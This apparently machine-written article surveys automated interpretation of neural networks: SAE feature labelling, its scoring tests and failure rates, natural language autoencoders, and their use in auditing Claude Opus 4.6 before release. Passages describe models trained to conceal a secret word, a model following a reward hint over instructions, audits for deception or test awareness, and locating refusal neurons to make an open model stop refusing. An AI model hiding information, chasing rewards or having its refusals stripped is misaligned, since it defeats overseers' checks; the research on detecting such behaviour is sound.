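# The social effects of automated interpretation of neural networks

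## What an automated interpretation pipeline does and whom it affects

Automated interpretation uses AI systems to write large numbers of plain-language explanations of what happens inside neural networks. An interpretation pipeline is the largely automatic process that produces them. It passes internal data from a network (the target model) to another AI model that writes explanations (the explainer model), and returns the text, often with a quality score. In 2023 OpenAI ran such a pipeline on GPT-2, which was already an old language model. By 2026 Anthropic was using a very different version of the idea to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release.

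People who build these pipelines mostly hope to catch faults that a model's outputs don't reveal, such as biased rules of thumb or deception. But the explanations the pipelines produce can be wrong, and many of the people who rely on them have no way to check them.

### Activations, neurons and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents the token as a long list of numbers called an activation. These activations must contain any information the model has extracted from the text, but a person can't tell what the numbers mean just by looking at them.

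A neuron is a computing unit in the network that produces one number. Researchers have traditionally studied neurons by hand, collecting the texts that produce a neuron's highest numbers and working out what those texts have in common. Modern models have too many neurons for this to be practical. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, has 458,752 neurons of the kind that researchers usually study. Most neurons also respond to several unrelated things, so no short description fits them.

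Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in activations that they treat as each representing one concept. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to reproduce an activation after passing it through a much wider layer in which almost every unit must stay at zero. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) studied Google's Gemma 2 9B model using SAEs whose wide layer has 131,000 units, a few dozen of which are active at a time. Each unit counts as one feature and tends to respond to a narrower range of texts than a neuron does.

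That solves one problem but makes the other worse. An SAE of this size at each of Gemma's 42 layers yields about 5.5 million features. At one minute per feature, a person would need about 46 working years to go through them all.

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, object that SAEs offer no theoretical guarantee of recovering a unique set of features and that they treat each feature in isolation. A different set of features might describe the same activations equally well. A label therefore describes an entry in one learned dictionary, and it doesn't show whether the target model computes with that entry.

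### From example texts to a scored label

The current labelling pipeline dates from 2023, when OpenAI used GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for each of 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), describes the procedure. OpenAI's researchers ran GPT-2 over 50,000 texts, took the 20 on which a given neuron was most active, and had GPT-4 write a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then used the explanation to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of a text. The explanation scored higher the closer these predictions were to the neuron's actual activity.

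Most explanations scored poorly. A little over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. OpenAI found most of those neurons not very interesting.

In July 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, extended the method from neurons to SAE features and published code for using it on open models. Paulo and colleagues, most of them from EleutherAI, describe the mature version and illustrate it with a single feature.

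The target model processes ten million tokens, mostly web text, and the SAE records where each feature is active. The feature in the illustration is active in fragments such as "will return to about its", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". In the standard set-up, the pipeline picks 40 passages of 32 tokens each, marks the tokens on which the feature was active, notes how strongly, and passes all of this to the explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B. The explainer's task is to describe concisely what the marked words share. For this feature it wrote "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", and added that these often indicate a return, a reversal or a shift.

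A scorer, also a language model, then receives the label and a mix of passages and has to pick out those that activate the feature. In the illustration, it receives five passages and answers 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. A proper test uses 100 activating passages and 100 others, and the label's score is the share of correct answers.

The label in this example seems rather broad for a feature whose examples are nearly all about going back. A label's breadth depends a good deal on which passages the explainer sees. For another feature, the strongest examples alone led to a label about buffers that separate or protect things. A sample from the whole range of activity led to a label that also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and this wider label worked far better for distinguishing activating passages from others (0.93 against 0.74). Paulo and colleagues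 saw the reverse with a third feature. The strongest examples led to a clear label about food and leftovers, while the wider sample led to a confused label about prepositions and articles that scored little better than chance.

Some features get no label because nothing in the sample of text activates them. In the large Gemma SAEs, 15% of features did not activate on any of the ten million tokens. With text closer to the SAEs' training data, the figure fell to 1%. The people who choose the sample therefore partly determine what the pipeline can find.

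Other features can be understood only through their effects on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found one that causes Gemma to produce words related to reputation, although the texts that activate it show no simple pattern. To explain such features, they changed each feature's strength while the model was generating text and had the explainer describe how the output changed.

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, returned to neurons and spent more effort on each. Their pipeline, built at the research organisation Transluce, writes 25 candidate descriptions per neuron and keeps the one with the best score. They show why with five candidates for a single neuron. One reads "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" and scored 0.01. Another lists word fragments that contain "ab", as in "stab" and "LAB", and scored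 0.86. All five are fluent, and a reader who saw only the worst would have no particular reason to doubt it.

Researchers call an explanation faithful when it describes what in the model produced the behaviour, rather than just sounding plausible. A high score is some evidence of faithfulness, but not proof. OpenAI acknowledged that its explanations describe a correlation between texts and activity, so even a high-scoring one could fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

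The procedure can be applied to anything that assigns a number to a piece of text, not only to neurons and SAE features. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) applied the same labelling method to the signals that steer attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information from one token to another. By their statistical test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small had an interpretable label, compared with 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B. Atkinson and Feucht also discuss a method by Singh, Hsu and colleagues that labels parts of language models as well as voxels, the small volumes of brain tissue that an fMRI scanner measures.

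### Agents that run experiments

A labelling pipeline works from a fixed set of examples. If two explanations fit those examples equally well, the pipeline cannot construct a new example to distinguish them, whereas an investigating agent can.

MAIA, an agent that Tamar Rott Shaham, Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues introduced in 2024, investigates questions such as what a certain neuron in an image model responds to. It runs on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. MAIA retrieves the images that activate the neuron most, generates new ones from a written prompt, edits existing ones, and checks how the activation changes. It logs the result and plans the next experiment. Its developers also used it to look for classes in an image classifier that were biased towards one subset of the images they should cover.

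Agents for language models followed in 2025, when Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic built an auditing agent that investigates a target model with a set of tools and reports what it finds. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that converses with the target model, inspects the model's internals, searches the training data where it has access, forms and tests hypotheses, and then submits a written report. Because the report is an argument, checking it means going over the investigation, whereas a scorer can test a label against 200 passages in seconds.

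### Turning an activation into text

An activation verbalizer is a language model trained to turn an activation directly into text. It doesn't need a ready-made list of neurons or features, which labeling and agents both tend to rely on.

Most earlier verbalizers learned from questions with known answers. Researchers would take an activation from a conversation in which the assistant had instructions to bring up quantum mechanics, say, and train the verbalizer to answer questions about what the assistant was doing. This confines the training to matters on which somebody already has the answer. The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic published on 7 May 2026, avoids the restriction by adding a model that works in the opposite direction. (An independent researcher, Chalnev, arrived at a closely related design at about the same time.)

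The two halves of an NLA, the verbalizer and the reconstructor, both start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives a single activation, in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation from them. The verbalizer gets a larger reward when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original, so over many rounds its text comes to carry more of what the activation contained. Nobody has to supply correct explanations, because the rebuilt activation is scored against the original.

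This reward doesn't depend on whether the text is true, or even readable. Two models could in principle develop a private code, and in some early runs the text did degenerate into gibberish while the reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues countered this by first training both halves on summaries written by another Claude model, and by penalising the verbalizer for drifting from ordinary language. The finished NLAs capture 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

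In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 is given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and has to complete the couplet. At the line break, before the model has written anything, the NLA's text already mentions a rabbit repeatedly. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese in that text, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and steered the model in the direction of the difference. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. The result is decent evidence that the text reflected something the model goes on to use.

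But the NLA's explanations of this poem also refer to an earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", which appears nowhere in the prompt. A specific claim that the source doesn't support is a confabulation. The researchers advise reading NLA output for its recurring themes and distrusting the details.

### What the pipelines cost

Who can run a pipeline depends on its price, and the price of labelling has fallen steeply. EleutherAI estimated in July 2024 that its pipeline could interpret 1.5 million GPT-2 features for $1,300, compared with around $200,000 using earlier methods. The published figures do not all cover the same task, and they reflect prices from 2024 and early 2025.

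| Source | What the price covers | Published price | Per neuron or feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EleutherAI | Interpreting 1.5 million features, with Llama 3.1 | $1,300 | $0.0009 |
| EleutherAI | The same, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $8,500 | $0.006 |
| Choi and colleagues | Describing a neuron, best of many candidates | $0.046 | $0.046 |
| Paulo and colleagues | Writing labels for 1 million features, with Llama 3.1 70B | $200 | $0.0002 |
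| Paulo and colleagues | Scoring 100,000 labels on 100 passages each, with Llama 70B | $588 | $0.006 |
| Paulo and colleagues | The same, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $5,500 | $0.055 |

At the price that Choi and colleagues give, describing every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct costs about $21,000. A university group or a small auditing firm could pay this one-off cost but doesn't need to, because Transluce has published the descriptions and anyone can look them up.

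The table also shows that checking a label costs more than writing it. By Paulo and colleagues' figures, testing a label on 100 passages costs about thirty times as much as producing it, so anyone short of money will be tempted to cut back on testing.

NLAs have different computing requirements. For Gemma-3-27B, a medium-sized open model, the reinforcement-learning stage alone took Fraser-Taliente and colleagues a day and a half on two machines with eight H100 processors each, or 576 processor-hours. They warn that the whole procedure may require too much compute for the largest models. Running a trained NLA also takes substantial compute, since the verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for every activation it explains. Covering a 10,000-token transcript would take some five million tokens, and the researchers consider anything much longer impractical. Audits often involve longer transcripts,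 so someone has to decide which parts to read.

Access is a barrier as well as money. These methods all need the target model's activations, and only the developer of a closed commercial model has those, unless it gives others access. Anthropic released its NLA training code, along with trained NLAs for several open models, which outsiders can also try on Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability research. It has not released the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6.

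### Whom it affects

Developers are the heaviest users of automated interpretation so far, and they have the most control over it because they see the activations, choose the tools, and decide how much of the result to publish. Outside auditors depend on the access the developer gives them. A regulator will often see an explanation only as a line in someone else's report, and a firm that deploys another company's model may not see even that.

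People who are subject to a model's decisions, in hiring or lending for instance, could benefit if neuron descriptions expose spurious correlations that make the model less accurate or less fair, as Choi and colleagues hope. But they could be harmed if an organisation gives them a fluent but false explanation. They can also become the subject of the explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs mention traits of a user, such as gender or occupation, that the model can infer from the context. An auditor looking for discrimination would want to know this, but the explanation also records a guess about something the user may never have disclosed.

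Scientists want to learn what models have found in data that people have missed, and the work on brain scans suggests that interpretation tools will spread to other fields. The tools are also what researchers call dual-use, and they will reach people who want to misuse them. Transluce's descriptions feed an interface that lets users steer a model by editing groups of neurons, such as those tied to a misleading cue. Someone who wanted an open model to stop refusing dangerous requests could search the same kind of descriptions for neurons associated with refusal.

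The papers give uneven attention to these effects. Some machine-learning conferences ask authors for a broader-impact statement, a paragraph on the social consequences of their work. Paulo and colleagues write in theirs that there are many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". But a page earlier they name steering and editing models among the uses of better labels, and it is easy to think of people whom either use would affect.

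OpenAI's researchers said more about the benefit. They eventually want to interpret their largest models to detect safety problems before and after deployment, though they admit that the method was a long way from detecting anything like dishonesty. The Anthropic team can cite actual audits, and it worries most about faithfulness, because a verbalizer might draw its own inferences and describe structure that the activation doesn't contain. This would harm whoever believes the explanation. A better verbalizer would not remove the separate harms to people whom a model judges or describes, or the harms caused by people who misuse an accurate explanation.

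## Measuring how often the explanations are wrong

Researchers have no set of known correct explanations for what happens inside a neural network, so they test an explanation by using it to predict something they can check, such as which passages activate a feature, and counting the wrong predictions. Different tests catch different mistakes, so an error rate means little unless the reader knows which test produced it.

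### Four tests for a label

Simulation is the oldest test, and the one OpenAI used on GPT-2. A language model uses a feature's label to predict the feature's activity on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity. Suppose a feature's activity on the four words "they had to retreat" is 0, 0, 0, 8. A prediction of 0, 0, 0, 6 scores a perfect 1, because correlation ignores scale. A prediction of 0, 0, 6, 0 puts the activity in the right passage but on the wrong word, and scores −0.33.

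Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually run it on a small mix of random passages and passages where the feature is most active. Paulo and colleagues point out that this biases the score. A typical SAE feature is active in fewer than one in 10,000 contexts, and a label that fits only the strongest of these activations can score well even if it is wrong about the rest.

Their alternative, detection, takes less compute. It is the yes-or-no test used on the "return" and "retreat" label. Because each answer is short, they can test weak activity as well as strong. But the scorer judges only whole passages and doesn't have to identify the word that activated the feature. The label "legal documents" would probably pass even if the feature responded only to the word "pursuant".

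Fuzzing has the opposite weakness. The scorer gets passages with certain tokens marked and predicts whether those tokens activate the feature, so a label that names the right word but omits its context can do well. For example, if a feature responds to "bank" only in texts about rivers, the label "the word bank" could pass fuzzing, and detection would reveal the error only if some test passages were about money. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both tests, since a label that does well on fuzzing and badly on detection probably describes a word rather than a meaning.

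Simulation, detection and fuzzing all concern what activates a feature. Intervention scoring concerns what the feature does. The researchers strengthen the feature while the target model writes, and a scorer model then reads the result. The score is the average rise in the log-probability that the scorer gives to the label:

score = average of [log p(label | text with the feature strengthened) − log p(label | normal text)]

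Pushing hard enough on almost any feature would make it look easy to explain, because the model would write the same few words whatever the prompt. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only when they are pushed equally hard, as measured by how much the push changes the model's next-token predictions.

Even then, the test shows only what a feature can do when someone turns it up. Finding out whether the model depends on the feature in ordinary use requires removing it. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) removed SAE features from GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. Some features were very active for one particular name. Removing such a feature lowered the model's preference for that name by 0.7, compared with the right name's normal lead of 3.7. But with fifteen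 of these features removed at once, the model still got 98% of the prompts right. More selective features also tended to have weaker effects (correlation −0.56).

This evidence comes from one small model doing one task. Still, labels for those features would probably have passed all three activation tests, and anyone who took them to describe the mechanism would have been largely mistaken.

### How much the scores move

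A feature's score should stay roughly the same if someone repeats the test with different passages. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether it does. The researchers scored about 250 features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and varied one part of the pipeline at a time: the text corpus, the random draw of passages, the explainer model and the wording of the label.

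They summarise the results with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from consistent differences between features. A value of 1 means that every repeat gives each feature the same score, while 0 means that the differences in score between features are noise. They consider values below 0.5 poor.

| What changed | Simulation (Pythia / Apertus) | Detection (Pythia / Apertus) | Fuzzing (Pythia / Apertus) |
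| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw of passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Explainer model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

The second row is the most worrying because the random draw should not matter. On simulation and detection, the ten best features from one draw of the corpus overlapped with the ten best from another draw about as much as chance would predict. Rewording a label changed its fuzzing score even when the meaning stayed the same.

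A poor result in the first row is easier to excuse, because a feature may really be about something that one corpus contains and another doesn't. That excuse is weaker for the Pile and C4, which are both general collections of web text, but the scores disagreed between them too.

Averages were much steadier. Across the four corpora, the mean detection score for Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. A published average can therefore be sound even when the score for any particular label depends almost entirely on chance, which is a problem for anyone who has to rely on that label. Chance also makes it harder to compare SAE designs. The random draw accounted for 59% of the variation in Pythia's simulation scores, and the design of the SAE for less than 7%.

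A careful pipeline might do better than this. Van der Ben and colleagues sampled 10,000 passages of 32 tokens from each corpus, about a thirtieth of the text that Paulo and colleagues used, and a bigger sample should make the draws more alike. The intraclass correlation also falls when features hardly differ in quality, even if the noise is modest. The study concerns only whether scores are repeatable, and a perfectly repeatable score could still measure the wrong thing.

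### Good scores from random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers, erasing everything the models had learned. They then labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores from the random copies overlapped with those from the trained original. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of every token. The scores fell nearly to chance, so the scorer wasn't simply approving every label.

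This is probably because random layers scramble each word in a consistent way. Even after several layers, "return" still produces a recognisable pattern that an SAE can find, and the label "the word return" describes it correctly. Consistent with this, most features from the random copies responded to only one or a few tokens. Unlike those features, the ones from the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The labels for the random copies were therefore accurate, but they described the text rather than anything the model had learned.

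Some earlier studies found clearer differences between trained and random networks. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that label scores did separate a trained one-layer model from a random one, and Heap and colleagues also saw a wider gap in their smallest models. Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs recovered far more meaningful structure from networks trained on chess than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that language is unusual because its words are already rare and meaningful before any network processes them. The problem therefore seems worst for large language models, which people most want to audit. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely publish the random network's score beside the trained network's.

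Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the target model in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). In some SAEs they fixed at random the direction that each feature stands for, and in others the pattern that activates it. Labels from these partly random SAEs scored 0.87, against 0.90 for normal ones. The comparison makes the random SAEs look slightly better than they should, because the variant that came closest could still change its directions as long as their cosine similarity to the starting point stayed above 0.8, which allows a good deal of learning.

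Their other experiment is harder to dismiss because the true features were known in advance. They built artificial activations from 3,200 features, a few common and most rare, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four captured about 71% of the variance, which would normally seem respectable, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. The SAEs found mostly the common features and missed most of the rare ones.

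### Searching for a rare concept

Many safety uses depend on rare features. Suppose an SAE has a million features, of which 100 concern a dangerous topic, and the pipeline labels 95 of these correctly. Suppose it also wrongly gives the same label to 0.1% of the other 999,900 features, or about 1,000 of them. A search for the label then returns about 1,095 features, of which only 95, or about 9%, concern the topic.

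This hypothetical pipeline labels 99.9% of all features correctly. A balanced test would also make it look excellent. In a test of 100 dangerous features and 100 others, researchers would expect 95 correct hits and most likely no false ones. The scoring tests have the same problem with passages, since they typically use equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, while nearly all real text is non-activating. For even half of the search hits to be correct, the pipeline would have to mislabel no more than about one ordinary feature in 10,500.

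Retesting only the hits helps a lot and costs little. At the price Paulo and colleagues give for scoring labels with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, retesting all 1,095 hits would cost about $60. If the second test passed 95% of the real hits and 5% of the false ones, about 90 real and 50 false hits would remain, making 64% of the list real. This assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated, which may not be true if the same odd passages cause errors in both. Retesting also doesn't recover the five features that the pipeline missed, or any that the SAE never learned.

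A developer can work through such a list, but a regulator who reads in a summary that a model has about 1,100 features for the topic would overestimate the true number more than tenfold.

### What the NLA reward leaves out

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) produce no feature labels to score, but their training comes with a measure of its own. If h is the original activation and ĥ is the one that the reconstructor rebuilds from the text, the loss is the average squared distance between the two:

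loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report this as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where h̄ is the mean of all the activations:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the mean activation would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. If the mean is off by 0.8 on average and the rebuilt activation by 0.2, the FVE is 0.75. Initial training on summaries raises an NLA's FVE to 0.3 or 0.4, and reinforcement learning roughly doubles that.

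The reward does not depend on whether the text is true, so false text can earn it by helping the reconstructor. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses an example from September 2026 to show that true text can also earn nothing.

Suppose activations have length 1 and are equally likely to point right, left, up or down. For one that points right or left, the explanation "horizontal" is true and rules out half of the possibilities, but it doesn't help the reconstructor. If the reconstructor guesses "right", the squared distance is 0 when the activation points right and 4 when it points left, so the average is 2. If it guesses "up", the squared distance is 2 either way. With no explanation, a guess of "right" gives squared distances of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2, so the verbalizer's score doesn't improve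 when it says "horizontal".

In general, the best achievable loss depends only on the average of the activations that fit the text, and in this example right and left cancel out. Real activations have thousands of dimensions and don't have to come in exact opposites. The example proves that the blind spot exists but doesn't show how much information an NLA loses to it in practice.

### How much of the text has no support

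Lek and colleagues then tested the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A judge model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, split each explanation into assertions and compared them with the source, the text the target model had read up to that point. It marked each assertion as supported, contradicted or unsupported, and had to quote evidence for the first two verdicts. In a separate test, the judge saw only the explanation and answered multiple-choice questions about features of the source such as its topic, tense and language.

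| Target model | Assertions unsupported or contradicted | Share of the text they fill | Classification accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 84.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 85.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 82.7% |

Over three quarters of the assertions lack support, but a reader who sees only the explanations answers about four in five questions correctly. Both can be true because a false detail can still point to the right answer. For example, one source text says that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gives his real name as Kristopher Ellis, and later as Tracy Ellzell. A reader can tell from this that the text is about somebody's real name, but not what the name is.

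The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because a language model given the original text would do very well on such questions, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say of their own, similar tests. The test shows that information from the text can be recovered from the activation, but not that anyone needs an NLA to get it.

But the error figures may also overstate how often the explanations are wrong. "Unsupported" only means that a claim doesn't follow from the source text. In the couplet about the carrot, the NLA mentions "rabbit" at a line break, but the word does not appear in the text before that point. A judge of this kind would probably mark the mention as unsupported, although it was the most valuable part of the explanation and the steering experiment backed it up.

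The two teams disagree about whether training makes the explanations less accurate. For the Claude models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims that stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the procedure on three open models, the share of unsupported or contradicted assertions rose by up to 11 points, to around 80%. Most of the confabulation was therefore already present after the initial training on summaries, before reinforcement learning began. Lek and colleagues also report a strong correlation (0.78 to 0.96) between FVE and a confabulation index, but half of that index measures writing defects such as repetition and unfinished sentences, so the correlation overstates the link between FVE and false claims.

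### Identifying an activation without describing it

The critics' main objection is that an NLA's text may only need to identify an activation, without describing it accurately. Chalnev (2026) raised this about his own closely related system in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. The system wrote a description for each of 1,000 activations, rebuilt an activation from each description, and looked for the nearest match among the originals. The nearest match was the right one 95.7% of the time. Chalnev comments that this mostly confirms that the round trip works, not that the descriptions are good. In one of his examples, Alice gives apples to Bob, but the description has Sarah giving away marbles. The description is specific enough to find the activation again, even though it gets the person and the object wrong.

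Two papers from October 2026 develop the objection. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue on philosophical grounds that a successful reconstruction shows that the text contained enough information to recover the activation, but not that the text truly describes what the activation does. They contrast this with experiments in which researchers replace a feature for "Texas" with one for "California" and see the model's answer change from Austin to Sacramento. Such an experiment could have exposed a wrong label, whereas in an NLA the component that checks the text was trained together with the component that writes it.

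Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the objection on an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstructor scored texts by how closely the activation it rebuilt from each one matched the original. The NLA's own explanation scored higher than explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than near copies with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", in an average of only 60.2% of comparisons per conversation, where guessing would give 50%.

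The second figure comes from just 35 conversations and has a standard error of 6.7 points, so the true rate could be no better than chance or as high as 70%. The experiment also assumes that the NLA's explanation is the true one, but Lek and colleagues found over 90% of assertions unsupported in what is apparently the same NLA, so both versions may have been false in some pairs. The experiment does show that the reconstructor barely reacts when a single claim changes, so the training can't do much to make individual claims accurate.

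There is little evidence that the two halves of an NLA have developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French, and the FVE dropped only slightly. Denamganaï found much the same with paraphrases. The text means roughly what it appears to mean, though it isn't reliable about details.

Lek and colleagues also cite a finding by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner that NLAs with different starting points reached similar reconstruction accuracy but produced explanations that differed in plausibility. If two NLAs with the same FVE can differ in this way, a buyer or an auditor cannot use the FVE to decide which one to believe.

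### Which claims deserve more trust

Users of NLAs respond to these errors in several ways. One is to read the explanations for themes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had a smaller Claude model check the claims. Claims about the general subject held up more often than names or quotations. Given a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the NLA referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the passage never mentions. The false claims were usually related to the subject in this way.

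Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the NLA to the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims appearing at several tokens were more likely to be true than claims appearing at only one. They also deleted claims one at a time. On average, removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference is too noisy for judging a single claim. I would be surprised if repeated claims were fully independent evidence, since neighbouring activations have much in common and the same verbalizer describes them all.

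Editing experiments are better evidence. In one, a prompt asks Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number but hints that even numbers earn a reward, and the model nearly always gives an even one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and steered the model in the direction of the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it in a random direction. They conclude that the text had captured the model's belief about the reward.

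Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, in which the steering works much like an extra sentence in the prompt. On that reading, the experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn English into effective steering, but does not settle whether the state behind the choice is a belief. Editing claims known to be false and comparing the effects would help decide between the two readings.

Lek and colleagues also found evidence against the strongest form of the objection. They took pairs of texts such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and had a model answer "Who lent the book?" using only an explanation. After training, the right answer was roughly 3 to 11 times as probable with the matching explanation as with the explanation of the other text. The gap may be partly because the other text's explanation misleads the model, but the explanations clearly convey more than a topic.

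Their remedy, Flow-NLA, changes the reward. The reconstructor now receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the text, and has to remove the noise. In the four-direction example, suppose the noisy copy lies halfway between right and up. The word "horizontal" now helps the reconstructor by ruling out "up", so the verbalizer earns a reward for using it.

With this change, 72% of assertions for Qwen were unsupported or contradicted, compared with 84% when Lek and colleagues reran the original method. The figures were 61% compared with 78% for Gemma-3-12B, and 73% compared with 81% for Apertus. Flow-NLA therefore limits the growth of confabulation while keeping classification accuracy within a point, but most assertions still lack support, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward doesn't guarantee faithfulness either.

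### Claims about the model's reasoning

These confabulation rates all come from comparing explanations with the text that the model read. Auditors mostly want to know other things, such as whether the model suspects a test or plans to deceive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that their results do not cover such claims, and Denamganaï says the same of his. The error rate for claims about the model's reasoning could be higher or lower than the rate for claims about the source text.

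A low error rate on source text wouldn't show that the explanations are right about the model's reasoning. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* examines activation oracles, the earlier verbalizers that learned from questions with known answers. The paper reports that many of their apparent successes came from "text inversion", in which the oracle works out the nearby words from the activation and paraphrases them. An oracle could do this accurately without revealing anything about the model's reasoning.

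A verbalizer that recovers an arithmetic problem from the target model's activation may solve the problem itself and report the answer as though the target model had already found it.

Chalnev used arithmetic to check the explanations directly. He took activations from Qwen3-8B just before it answered problems such as "4 * 7 =". On problems of medium difficulty, a simple classifier could read the first digit of the answer from the activation every time. The written descriptions mostly gave numbers like 5, 10, 12 and 15, whatever the answer was. His system was early and fairly small, and larger NLAs may do better. But the descriptions left out information that the activations contained, and comparing them with the source text would not have revealed the omission. Chalnev could see it only because he knew the right answers in advance. An auditor usually doesn't know the right answer when an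 explanation makes a claim about what a model suspects or intends.

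## Using explanations to audit a model before release

Before releasing a model, a developer audits it for harmful tendencies that ordinary testing has missed. An audit that uses explanations usually starts with odd behaviour by the model. The auditors read explanations of the model's activations to find possible reasons for the behaviour, then test the most promising idea with a method that doesn't rely on those explanations. If the test supports the idea, they look for the cause in the training data and report what they found.

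The independent test is necessary because natural language autoencoders (NLAs) often get individual claims wrong. Auditors can still use these claims as leads, as long as they check each one by other means.

### From an odd reply to its cause

Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. One of the Russian replies came in a conversation about suicide and self-harm, where an answer the user can't read could do harm. The user had mentioned vodka, so that word was a plausible cause of the switch to Russian.

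Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on a conversation in which the model answered in Russian. The explanations repeatedly described the user as a non-native speaker whose first language was Russian, even before the word "vodka" appeared. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

They then took five transcripts, which had ended in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted how often the explanations named each language. The explanations persistently named the language of the eventual reply, long before the reply began, and hardly ever named other foreign languages. This is better evidence than any single explanation, because a verbalizer that was inventing languages would have named the wrong ones too.

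The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to guess the user's "real" language from faint cues and answer in it. They searched the training data and found such examples. They don't describe retraining the model without them, which would have shown whether the examples were the whole cause, but Anthropic at least had something specific to fix.

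Explanations also helped researchers investigate why Opus 4.6 kept giving 48 as the answer to a problem when its own working repeatedly gave 24. The researchers already suspected that the model had memorised maths problems with wrong answers, and the NLA helped them trace the behaviour to the training data.

A developer also has earlier versions of the same model, which outsiders usually lack. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted a model's activations from those of a version with further training and had an NLA describe the difference. They tried this on models that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word, and the description revealed the word for most of them. The most informative activations came from tokens before the user's prompt, so an auditor wouldn't need to know what to ask.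 The method was also tested on a harder task, detecting models that had become broadly harmful after training on bad advice in a narrow area. It beat a black-box baseline there, but not the best existing ways of comparing two models.

### Checking an explanation by a second method

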